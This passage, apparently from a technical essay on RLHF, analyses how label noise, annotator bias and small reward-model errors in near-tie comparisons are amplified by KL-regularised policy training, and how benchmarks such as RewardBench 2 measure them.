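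The number of labels needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. With 101 labels on the near tie, the majority would favour the worse response 31% of the time if no labels were flipped and 38% of the time if 20% were. Nine labels on a pair with a gap of 2, with no flips, would give the wrong majority only about once in 500 attempts.

For a near tie, the standard error of the fitted score gap is about 2/√n. With 100 labels that is 0.2, so a typical error is larger than the gap itself.

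### Learning from other pairs

Few developers would pay for 1,540 judgements of one pair of responses, such as two explanations of the sky, so preference datasets usually contain one label per pair. If each response's score could be set independently, a single label would not give a usable estimate of the gap between the two scores. The loss would keep falling as the chosen response's score moved further above the other's, so no finite gap would minimise it.

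Reward models avoid this because they use the same network weights to score every response. In the simplest version, the network turns each response into a list of features, such as whether it contains a worked example, and the score is a weighted sum of those features. A label on one pair then changes the scores of every response with the same features. If a worked example adds 0.1 to a response's true reward, labelling 1,540 different pairs, each with two responses that differ mainly in whether they contain one, is about as informative as labelling a single pair 1,540 times, so the model can learn about small differences without many labels on any one pair.

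The reward model learns annotators' mistakes in the same way. Suppose annotators slightly overvalue length, so that they score the longer response in a pair 0.1 too high. Across 10,000 otherwise close pairs, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.02, so the bias is five times the standard error and easy to detect. Training will add this bias to the score of every long response, including responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. If annotators rewarded cautious phrasing where a plain answer was better, the model would likewise learn to favour hedging.

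An annotator's habit teaches the reward model to favour a kind of answer only if the habit depends on something in the response. Some annotators tend to choose whichever response they read first. If the display order is random, a label that follows the order is a coin toss, so 20% of such labels have the same effect as a 10% flip rate. They shrink the reward gaps between responses but don't favour any kind of answer. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, where position bias adds variance but leaves the expected update unchanged.

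An isolated mistake doesn't follow such a pattern. Suppose the reward model scores a sound answer 2 points above a garbled one, and an annotator clicks on the garbled one by accident. The wrong label pushes on the scores with a strength of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a correct label on the same pair. If the two responses differ only in common features, thousands of other labels will counteract this push. But a large network can also memorise the mistake, using details peculiar to that pair, such as an unusual phrase, to raise the garbled answer's score without changing many others.

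Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) note in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that developers limit memorisation by stopping reward-model training early, typically after only one or two passes over the data. They stopped the main phase of their own training when the loss reached 0.3. Whether that is early enough depends on how noisy the labels are. If every pair had a clear winner and annotators got 20% of them wrong, no model could achieve an average loss below 0.50 on new pairs. A training loss of 0.3 on such data would mean that the network had begun to memorise, though it might not mean that on cleaner labels.

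I expect a memorised labelling mistake to do less harm than a shared bias of the same average size, because it mainly affects the scores of responses that resemble the mislabelled ones, and a policy produces new text. Memorised mistakes still do some harm, because many of them together add unpredictable errors to the scores of new responses.

Sharing weights can also cause errors when the labels are perfect. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations of annotators, the fitted model ranks a pair of responses the wrong way round even though every annotator prefers the same one. The training loss is a sum over all comparisons, so the weights that suit most of them can misorder a pair whose distinguishing features matter little elsewhere. Later work extended the result to richer models. The theorem proves that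 such cases exist, but not how common they are.

### Errors that reverse the order

Annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. This instance-dependent noise makes near ties harder to learn but does not necessarily reverse them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that if the flip rate depends only on the size of the gap and stays below one half, the average label still favours the better response. With a 40% flip rate on the two explanations of the sky, A would still win 50.5% of the labels. Detecting that advantage by the earlier standard would take about 38,500 comparisons.

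Label noise is more likely to change the order of the responses when the flip rate depends on their content. Suppose explanation A uses a technical term that confuses annotators, so they reverse 20% of their judgements whenever A is in the pair. Explanation C, which garbles the physics, scores 2 below A, and annotators make no errors when comparing it with B. The labels then favour A over B 51.5% of the time, A over C 73% of the time and B over C 87% of the time.

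All of these majorities are correct. But A's average win rate is 62%, while B's is 68%, because B gets full credit for beating C. With unlimited labels, spread equally over the three pairs, the best-fitting scores put B ahead of A by 0.17, although A is truly better by 0.1. The direct comparison between A and B is too close to even to outweigh the distorted comparisons with C.

Systematic bias can reverse a pair more directly. A steady bias reverses exactly those pairs in which the response it favours is truly worse, but by less than the bias. If annotators' taste for length adds 0.3 to the longer response's score, and that response is truly worse by 0.1, the labels will favour it as though it were better by 0.2. More labels will only make the reward model fit this wrong ranking more closely. The same bias would reduce a true gap of 2 to 1.7 without changing the ranking, so a test on clear-cut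 pairs could miss it.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide the expected shortfall of a trained policy into several parts. One part comes from using a model that can't represent people's real preferences, and it stays the same however many labels developers collect. Another comes from the variance of the fitted parameters and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

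Labels from language models also contain both systematic bias and random error. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse the error in each training update. When all the labels come from a language model, the expected squared error is the square of the bias plus a variance term divided by the number of labels. A larger batch therefore reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. They cite verbosity and sycophancy as known biases of language models used as judges.

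A reversal can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a prompt asks for a satay noodle recipe. Response A gives the recipe, and response B adds a paragraph on replacing the peanuts. Three quarters of annotators find the extra paragraph a slight nuisance and prefer A by 1. The other quarter cook for someone with an allergy and prefer B by 5. The average preference for A is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so B is better on average even though most annotators prefer A.

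But the labels favour A. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of the first group and fewer than 1% of the second choose A. A therefore wins 55% of the labels, and the fitted gap is 0.2 in A's favour. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the labels because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 5 already chooses it 99% of the time, so a stronger preference could hardly change their labels. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in which response gives the higher average reward.

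Whether this counts as an error in the reward model is debatable. If the "true" gap means the one that unlimited labels from this population would produce, then 0.2 is correct. The order is wrong only if developers want the highest average reward, and that target assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which some would dispute. But developers can't tell from the labels alone that they face this choice of target, because a mild, uniform preference for A could produce the same 55%.

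### Variation without mistakes

One could object that a label favouring B isn't an error, because the Bradley–Terry model already predicts that 475 of a thousand annotators will prefer B, and the fitting procedure accounts for such variation.

A label that favours the lower-scoring response is not necessarily a mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats flips as corruption that happens after an annotator has made a Bradley–Terry choice, for example because of distraction or malicious editing. On this view, a person who sincerely prefers the lower-scoring response contributes no flip, so a dataset can contain many such labels and no mistakes. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels that a noiseless comparison would have given.

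Developers therefore shouldn't delete labels just because they disagree with the higher score. The reward model learns from the dissenting votes that the responses are close. If developers removed every vote for B from the near tie, the remaining labels would be unanimous and the fitted gap would grow far beyond 0.1.

But calling the variation legitimate doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The figure of 1,540 comparisons already assumed no flips, slips or carelessness. Near ties are hard because a choice between equals varies as much as a two-way choice can. Flips add almost nothing to that variation, but they weaken the signal. A developer with one honest label on each near tie has far too little information to estimate the gap between the two responses, unless other pairs supply it.

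Results on the simulated dataset were consistent with this. The scaling trend the researchers were testing persisted with noisy labels, but the results followed it less closely. Their theory predicts the same trend under noise only when there are more comparisons, and they suggest that in practice more samples are needed to average out the noise.

### Retraining on the same labels

If the labels leave small gaps poorly determined, reward models trained on the same labels might score the same responses differently. Banerjee and Gopalan tested this with Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. Their training data contained about 50,000 preference pairs from public datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback.

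The researchers first trained one complete reward model. They then added nine more output layers, or heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads on the same data. Each head converts the network's 2,048 internal features into a score. The researchers compared the ten scores for each preferred response in four RewardBench sets and found variances from 3 to 14 (standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.7). For scale, a gap of 2 between two responses' scores means an 88% win rate for the higher-scoring one.

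Those numbers could overstate the disagreement that matters, because adding a constant to every score changes no predictions. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore looked at the gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and found that these varied between heads too, so the heads don't differ only by a constant. They could still rank the responses identically and differ in how widely they spread their scores, and the paper doesn't report how often two heads disagreed about which response was better.

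The design also makes it hard to tell where the disagreement came from. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports the same experiment with more detail about the training. All ten heads learned together from a summed loss, so they saw the same examples in the same order. With the network frozen, the logistic loss has no separate local optima, so long training should have brought the heads' predictions close together. But the heads trained for only 2,060 steps, half a pass over the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With their optimiser and declining learning rate, each weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total, similar in size to the random values such a layer commonly starts with. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the starting values.

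On the other hand, freezing the network removed other sources of variation. Ten fully separate training runs could have learned different features as well as different weights for them. The experiment shows that identically configured heads can disagree, but its variances don't reliably estimate how much complete reward models would disagree.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers a better test of retraining. It trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model, updating small adapter layers throughout the network instead of only the output. The training ran five times on the UltraFeedback dataset with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data, and five more times with a single seed, to measure the variation from hardware and software. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, in percentage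 points.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Five different seeds | Same seed, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Maths | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Overall | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The Ties category, which includes questions with several equally good answers, varied most. The overall score was so stable that a developer who checked only that score could miss the effect of the seed. The single-seed runs rule out hardware as the main cause of the instability on Ties.

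The ranking of the categories is less certain because there were only five runs per condition. A difference as large as the one between Ties and Safety could easily arise by chance, and results for a category with few questions would also fluctuate more. The experiment measured benchmark results rather than the scores of individual responses, and a language model supplied the preference ratings. Still, the results agree with the expectation from the sample-size calculation that retraining matters most where the differences in quality are small.

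Retraining can reveal only part of the error in a fitted gap. Both experiments reused one set of labels, so neither measured how much the scores would change if different annotators had judged the same pairs. If the annotators tended to prefer longer responses, every retrained model is likely to learn that bias, so ten reward models may agree about a near tie because they share it.

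## How a small reward gap becomes a large policy shift

Suppose a reward model correctly scores explanation A 0.1 above explanation B in the near tie about the blue sky. People would pick A 52.5% of the time. The trained policy may write A far more often, because the KL-regularised solution depends on the gap divided by β, and developers often choose a β well below 1.

### Two responses to one prompt

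Under the closed-form solution, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the odds start at 1. Leaving other responses aside, A's new share is then σ(gap/β). For a gap of 0.1:

| β | Gap divided by β | Factor applied to the odds | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
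| 0.01 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At β = 1, the policy's share of A equals the Bradley–Terry probability, so the policy writes A as often as people would choose it over B. At β = 0.05, it favours A over B as strongly as people favour A over explanation C, which gets the physics wrong.

Only the ratio of the reward scale to β matters, so a gap of 1 at β = 0.5 would give the same policy as a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.05. The logistic loss sets a natural scale, on which a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. But many training methods rescale the scores afterwards, and some do so separately for each prompt.

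Random label flips also change the ratio. If annotators mistakenly reverse 20% of the labels, the fitted gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, and A's share at β = 0.05 falls from 88% to 77%. Lowering β to 0.03 would restore the 88%. But the sampling error in the fitted gap is about 2/√n with or without flips, so the lower β also magnifies the effect of that error by two thirds.

With 100 labels on the pair and no flips, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.2, which is four times a β of 0.05. In about 63% of cases, the policy gives more than 90% of the probability to one of the two explanations. That explanation is B in 15% of all cases.

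Small systematic errors do similar damage. When A's technical term confused annotators in the earlier example, comparisons with the garbled explanation C put B's reward 0.17 above A's. At β = 0.05, this would leave A with 3% of the probability. If the developer had left C out, the labels on A and B alone would have put A's reward 0.06 above B's and given A 77%. The choice of other responses to include can therefore decide which of two good answers the model gives.

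Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicates. A language model may phrase one answer in dozens of ways and another in only a few. The number of variants in the comparison pool can change the fitted scores, and therefore the total probability that the policy gives each answer. Ideally, adding a near-copy of one response would barely change the scores of unrelated ones, but Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't guarantee this.

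### Many equally good responses

A prompt usually has far more than two plausible responses. Suppose they are all equally good, but an oversensitive reward model adds an independent Gaussian error e to each one's reward, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the reference probabilities, and that there are enough responses for averages over them to be close to their expected values.

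We can set the common true score to zero, since constants cancel. The normalising sum Z(x) is then the average of exp(e/β) over the reference policy's responses, which for a Gaussian is exp(s²/(2β²)). The policy reweights each response by exp(e/β), so among the responses it writes, the errors have a density proportional to

exp(−e²/(2s²)) · exp(e/β), which is proportional to exp(−(e − s²/β)²/(2s²)).

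This is the same Gaussian shifted up by s²/β, so the average learned reward rises by that amount while the average quality does not change.

The divergence from the reference policy is the average of log(π*/π_ref), which equals e/β − log Z(x) for each response. Its average is

s²/β² − s²/(2β²) = s²/(2β²).

Divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the learned reward rises by 0.2, or two standard deviations of the scores, and the policy diverges from the reference policy by 2 nats. A policy that kept only a random 14% of the reference policy's responses would diverge by the same amount. The run would look successful on a chart of the learned reward. Halving β would double the apparent gain and quadruple the divergence.

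The formula breaks down when β is very small. At β = 0.01 it gives a divergence of 50 nats, but with a thousand equally likely responses the divergence can't exceed ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The policy puts most of its probability on the few responses with the largest positive errors. Paraphrases probably share much of their error, so the relevant count is closer to the number of distinct answers than to the number of possible texts. The Gaussian assumption also matters, because heavier-tailed errors would give the policy more extreme scores to exploit.

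Uneven noise can change what kind of answer the model gives. Suppose half of the reference policy's explanations use an analogy and half don't, with the same average quality and the same average score. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the analogies and 0.05 on the plain explanations. Apart from the shared Z(x), training multiplies each group's total probability by the group's average of exp(e/β). At β = 0.05 these averages are e² and e^0.5, so the analogies' share rises from 50% to 82%. This happens because the reward model scores analogies less consistently, and the exponential increases the weight of overscored answers more than it reduces the weight of underscored ones.

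### When some responses are better

Now let true quality vary as well, with standard deviation t and independently of the error. The learned score is the sum of the two, so training raises the average quality by t²/β and the average error by s²/β. The divergence becomes (t² + s²)/(2β²), and the share of it that the policy spends on error is

s² / (s² + t²).

The table keeps s at 0.1 and β at 0.05.

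| Spread of true quality, t | Rise in learned reward | Rise in true quality | Divergence (nats) | Share spent on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 10.0 | 20% |

The share doesn't depend on the coefficient β, so a stronger penalty reduces the total divergence but leaves the same proportion wasted. In the row where t is 0.1, the same 4 nats could have raised quality by 0.28 instead of 0.20 with a perfect reward model.

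A developer who knew s and t could correct for the error by shrinking every score towards the prompt's average by the factor t²/(s² + t²). This is the usual statistical treatment of a noisy measurement, and is equivalent to multiplying β by the inverse of that factor. In the table's last three rows, the developer would multiply β by 5, 2 and 1.25. A single β for all prompts can't do this, because a value that suits prompts whose responses differ a lot is too small for prompts whose responses are nearly equal.

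### A cliff and a slope

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) asked how far the optimal policy can move when the reward changes slightly. Xu treats writing as a series of choices, each adding one token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two tokens tie for best at some point in the text, and the value of the second then rises by a tiny amount ε. Xu works backwards to a reward function that produces this change, and shows that it differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

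An optimal policy that always chose the first token must now always choose the second, however small ε is. A policy that split its choices evenly among m tied tokens moves (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is half for two tokens and 90% for ten.

Xu shows that the best achievable value barely changes, moving by at most the reward error divided by 1 − γ. This stability would be enough in Go, where only winning matters. But people read what a language model writes, so a jump between two equally rewarded answers changes what they get.

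Developers sometimes cause such jumps on purpose. Xu's examples are a small bonus for the right format and a small penalty for length, either of which can break a tie between equally correct answers. If the reward model slightly overvalues long answers by accident, an unregularised policy will choose the longer of two otherwise tied answers as reliably as it would with a deliberate bonus for length.

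Exact ties are presumably rare among neural network outputs. In a near tie with a true gap of 0.1, an unregularised policy does not change until errors shift the gap by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction. Errors that large can easily occur, because the standard error with 100 labels is 0.2.

Regularisation removes the jump. Xu analyses an objective that adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. If no reward changes by more than δ, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)). Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of choices. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but treating the whole response as a single action leaves no later rewards, so we can set γ to zero.

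Xu presents the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the optimal policy closest to the starting model. A bound for it follows from the one for entropy, because the penalised objective can be rewritten as

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r + β log π_ref] + β · entropy(π).

So a KL penalty is entropy regularisation with α = β and an extra β log π_ref in each response's score. An error in the reward model doesn't affect that extra term, which drops out when we compare the policies with and without the error. Therefore

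total variation ≤ δ/(2β).

To check this on the blue-sky example, suppose the two explanations have the same true reward, but the reward model scores A 0.1 higher than B. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the policy, so we can treat this as an error of +0.05 on A and −0.05 on B, which gives δ = 0.05.

| β | Actual shift towards A (percentage points) | Largest shift the bound allows |
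|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 38.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 49.995 | 250, so no limit |

The penalty thus makes A's share change smoothly with the reward gap instead of jumping, but the change is steep when β is small. Starting from an exact tie, a spurious gap of 0.01 moves A's share by a quarter of a percentage point at β = 1, by 5 percentage points at β = 0.05 and by 23 at β = 0.01.

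The bound weakens as the number of responses grows, because it depends on the largest error. In the Gaussian example with s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the total variation from the reference policy is 68%. Among a thousand responses, the largest error would typically be about 0.32, and the bound would allow a total variation of more than 300%.

Developers have good reason to accept a steep slope, because it removes clearly bad answers. At β = 1, a policy that started out equally likely to write A and the garbled explanation C would still write C 12% of the time. At β = 0.05, it would practically never do so. But a β that small also makes the policy much more likely to write one of two answers than the other when their rewards are nearly equal.

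### Preference collapse

On questions of taste, always giving the same answer can be a mistake even when the reward model is perfect. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Without regularisation, the policy that maximises reward gives the majority's answer every time. The researchers argue that language models should instead reproduce the split, at least where there is no single correct answer. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether customers are divided 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

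Even with the KL penalty, the odds formula implies that the policy matches people's pairwise preferences only if β = 1 and the reference policy gives the responses equal probability. Xiao and colleagues focus on the bias from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces A 99 times as often as B, and 70% of people prefer B, the trained policy at β = 1 will still produce A about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where the trained policy almost never gives an answer that many people prefer. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

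A small β can also produce the same result, even when the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. A 70-to-30 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, so at β = 0.1 the answer that 30% of people prefer would get 0.02% of the probability. Even the 51-to-49 split would become 69 to 31 at β = 0.05 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference policies are by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two language models from Meta. In most pairs, the reference policy gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this imbalance. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls roughly exponentially as the text gets longer.

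This measurement may exaggerate the loss of opinions, because it compares exact texts. A long paragraph recommending tea is much less probable than the sentence "I would suggest coffee", but the model could recommend tea in many other ways. The reference policy might recommend tea and coffee equally often, even if one text in almost every pair is far more probable than the other.

Their remedy is to change the regulariser. They looked for a function R(π), added to each response's reward, that would make the optimal policy proportional to exp(r), with no β and no reference policy. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Substituting r = log π plus a constant and differentiating gives

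πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's responses, −log π is the entropy, so the method is entropy regularisation with a coefficient of exactly 1. This method would also stop the policy from amplifying reward errors. If the reward model estimated the blue-sky gap as 0.5 instead of 0.1, the policy would write A 62% of the time instead of 52.5%. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05 and equal reference probabilities, the same error would raise the frequency of A from 88% to 99.995%.

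Without a reference policy, however, nothing keeps the model's output close to ordinary language. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model may give them acceptable scores. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a value in the thousands indicates gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version, which applies the new regulariser to responses that the reference policy assigns a high enough probability and the usual KL penalty to the rest.

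The measure of success was the divergence between the policy's preferences within pairs and the reward model's. The conditional version reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, OPT's responses were also about twice as long (229 against 110 on average), and their entropy was slightly lower, although the method is meant to preserve variety.

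The better OPT result also used β = 0.1. In these experiments the researchers divided the learned reward by β before applying the regulariser, which made every gap, and every error in a gap, ten times larger in the preferences the policy was matching. Because the target is the reward model rather than people, a lower divergence doesn't show that the policy represents people better.

Matching preferences is also a questionable goal for most prompts. Xiao and colleagues exclude questions with a single correct answer. The example of A and C shows why, since a policy that matched people's choices would give the garbled physics 12% of the time. A developer would need to separate matters of taste from matters of fact before choosing a regulariser, and can't do so from the scores alone, because a gap of 2 can reflect either a minority taste or a common misunderstanding.

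### The case for greedy methods

Greedy methods, which optimise the current fitted reward under a KL penalty as if the reward were exact, still get good results in practice. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that earlier theory makes these methods look worse than they are because it measures them by whether they recover the entire ideal policy. In many applications, the reward model only needs to identify the best response.

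Kang therefore measures only the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model ranks highest. With n comparisons collected from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially in n, while the earlier guarantee for the whole policy improves only as 1/n. If the system keeps collecting labels and retraining, the total loss stays finite however long it runs, whereas the earlier guarantee allows a total that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

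The two standards can give very different results for the same reward model, as in the example of many equally good responses. The whole-policy shortfall is β times the divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one, by an identity in Kang's paper. In this example the ideal policy is the reference policy, so the shortfall is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. The loss by Kang's standard is zero, because the response the reward model ranks first is as good as any other.

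Kang's theorems don't cover that example because they require the best response to beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin, on every prompt and for every reward function the model might learn. Kang argues that users may not reliably notice smaller differences, but the requirement excludes near ties for first place, and the margin controls how fast the exponential falls. For a single pair with gap Δ and n labels, the standard bound on the chance of a wrong majority is exp(−n · ln cosh(Δ/2)). Reducing this bound by a factor of 2.7 takes just over two labels when the gap is 2, and about 800 when it is 0.1.

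The online result has a similar weakness. Its proof requires that the policy never move too far from the reference, which holds because bounded scores limit how much any probability can change. But with scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, so the theorem shows that the total loss is finite without showing that it is small.

A simpler argument for greedy methods doesn't need a margin. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, choosing the worse one loses little. A mistake loses more when the gap is larger, but is also less likely. With a standard error of 0.2 in the fitted gap, picking the higher-scoring of two responses loses at most about 0.034 on average, whatever the true gap.

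I find this convincing for a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several samples and cares only about average quality. It doesn't cover the loss of variety, because a policy that always gives the same one of ten equally good answers scores perfectly by this measure. It also doesn't show that small losses stay harmless when the same error affects every prompt.

### One wrong label and many

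The KL penalty does limit the damage from a single label, a result that comes from research on privacy. A procedure is differentially private if changing one entry in its data barely changes the probability of any output, so that nobody can infer much about one person's entry. Developers usually achieve this by adding noise, but *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling from the KL-regularised policy already provides some of this protection.

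Suppose that changing one label can change any response's score by at most d. The factor exp(score/β) for that response then changes by at most a factor of exp(d/β), and so does the sum Z(x). In the worst case the two changes reinforce each other, so no response's probability changes by more than a factor of

exp(2d/β).

At β = 0.05, a label that can move reward scores by 0.001 changes the policy's probabilities by at most 4%, while one that can move scores by 0.1 could change them by a factor of 55. The protection weakens as β falls, and it depends on individual labels having little effect on the reward model.

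To get a bound that tightens with more data, Zhang and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the labelled pairs cover every direction in the feature space well. The exponent in the bound is then proportional to 1/(nβ), so the bound allows each label less influence as the number of labels, n, grows. But the constants make the bound weak for large networks. Banerjee and Gopalan's experiment used 2,048 features and 50,000 labels. With those sizes, β = 0.05, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the bound allows one label to change a probability by a factor of about 31, even if the pairs cover the feature space as evenly as possible. The real influence is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

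The guarantee applies to only one sampled response. For ten responses the exponent is ten times as large, so the guarantee eventually offers no protection against someone who can query the model indefinitely. It also assumes the exact closed-form policy, though Zhang and colleagues show that a policy close enough to it keeps most of the guarantee.

The theorem only compares datasets that differ in a single label, which is the more serious limit for noisy labels. The bound for k changed labels has k times the exponent. If annotators share a habit that affects 20% of the labels, k grows in proportion to the dataset and cancels the 1/n, so collecting more labels no longer strengthens the bound.

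In the earlier length example, annotators' preference for long answers added 0.1 to the score of the longer response across 10,000 close pairs. Reversing any one of those labels would change the fitted bias by about 0.0004, and the policy's odds of a long answer by less than 1% at β = 0.05. The full bias multiplies those odds by 7.4. A model that used to write long answers half the time would write them 88% of the time on every prompt where length makes no real difference to quality.

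## How reward models score equally good responses

The policy calculations assumed that a reward model gives slightly different scores to responses of equal quality. Researchers can check this directly by scoring several equally good responses to the same prompt. Most evaluations of reward models instead report accuracy, which is the share of test cases in which the model gives the better response the higher score.

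### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one reward model scores explanation A of why the sky is blue 0.1 higher than explanation B and 2 higher than the garbled explanation C. Another scores A 5 higher than B and 10 higher than C. Both get 100% on a test that compares C with each of the others. But at β = 0.05, a policy trained on the first model would write A 88% of the time and B 12%, while one trained on the second would almost never write B.

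*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* describes a similar divergence between real networks. Reward models that performed alike on familiar data gave very different rewards to the text that policies produced, and the random seed used in pretraining strongly influenced the resulting policies.

Benchmark designers need a correct verdict for every test case, so they mostly choose cases with a clear winner. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks. JudgeBench has 620 pairs that emphasise factual and logical correctness. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, marked right or wrong. The usual best-of-N test checks only whether the top-scoring response is correct. A researcher could also use PPE Correctness to measure how widely scores vary among correct responses, although those responses may still differ in clarity.

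For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators recorded how much better the chosen response was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward models were most accurate on pairs rated "significantly better", and their accuracy fell gradually as the responses became more similar.

Some of that fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because even a perfect reward model can't predict individual labels on near ties much better than chance. Low accuracy on close pairs therefore doesn't show whether the errors come from the scores or the labels. It also doesn't show whether the reward model scored the two responses 0.1 or 10 apart.

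*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracy separately for a subset of similar responses. However, similar responses can differ greatly in quality, as when one of two otherwise identical proofs contains a wrong sign. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the part of its benchmark devoted to ties because that part didn't fit the evaluation.

### The Ties category of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. One category has 102 prompts that each have several correct answers. For example, one prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. In the other five categories, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

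The Ties score combines two tests. To pass the accuracy test, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one. To pass the margin test, the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one must exceed the spread among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues want the incentive for correctness to outweigh any incentive to keep giving the same correct answer.

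A reward model can pass both tests and still strongly favour one of two equally good answers. Suppose it gives "red" 1.9, "violet" 1.0 and the best wrong answer 0. The margin is 1.0 and the spread is 0.9, so the model passes. But at β = 0.05, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of "red" over "violet" by e^18, or about 66 million.

A high overall score doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. The highest-ranked model that Malik and colleagues tested, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 across the benchmark but scored 81.2 on Ties. The third-ranked model scored 90.6 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which the Rufus-Air recipe uses for training, scored 96.4 for recognising on-topic answers but 72.9 on Ties.

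Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on standard tasks. The models' benchmark averages correlated strongly with the results (0.87), but their Ties scores correlated less strongly. The researchers explain that the tasks don't directly test what Ties measures. Uneven scores among good responses also do little harm when a developer only picks one of them, but they do more harm in policy training.

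### Two measures instead of one

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose replacing accuracy with two measures. They assume that every response has a whole-number true quality u, so two responses can be exactly equal. Discriminative ability is the probability that a reward model scores the better of two unequal responses higher. Specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good responses the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

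Neural networks rarely give two texts exactly the same score, so both measures need a tolerance. The paper calls it ε, but we will write τ because ε already stands for the flip rate:

discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + τ, given u(A) > u(B))

specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ τ, given u(A) = u(B)).

At zero tolerance, accuracy is an average of the two measures, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs in the test. Specificity therefore doesn't affect accuracy on a benchmark without equal pairs.

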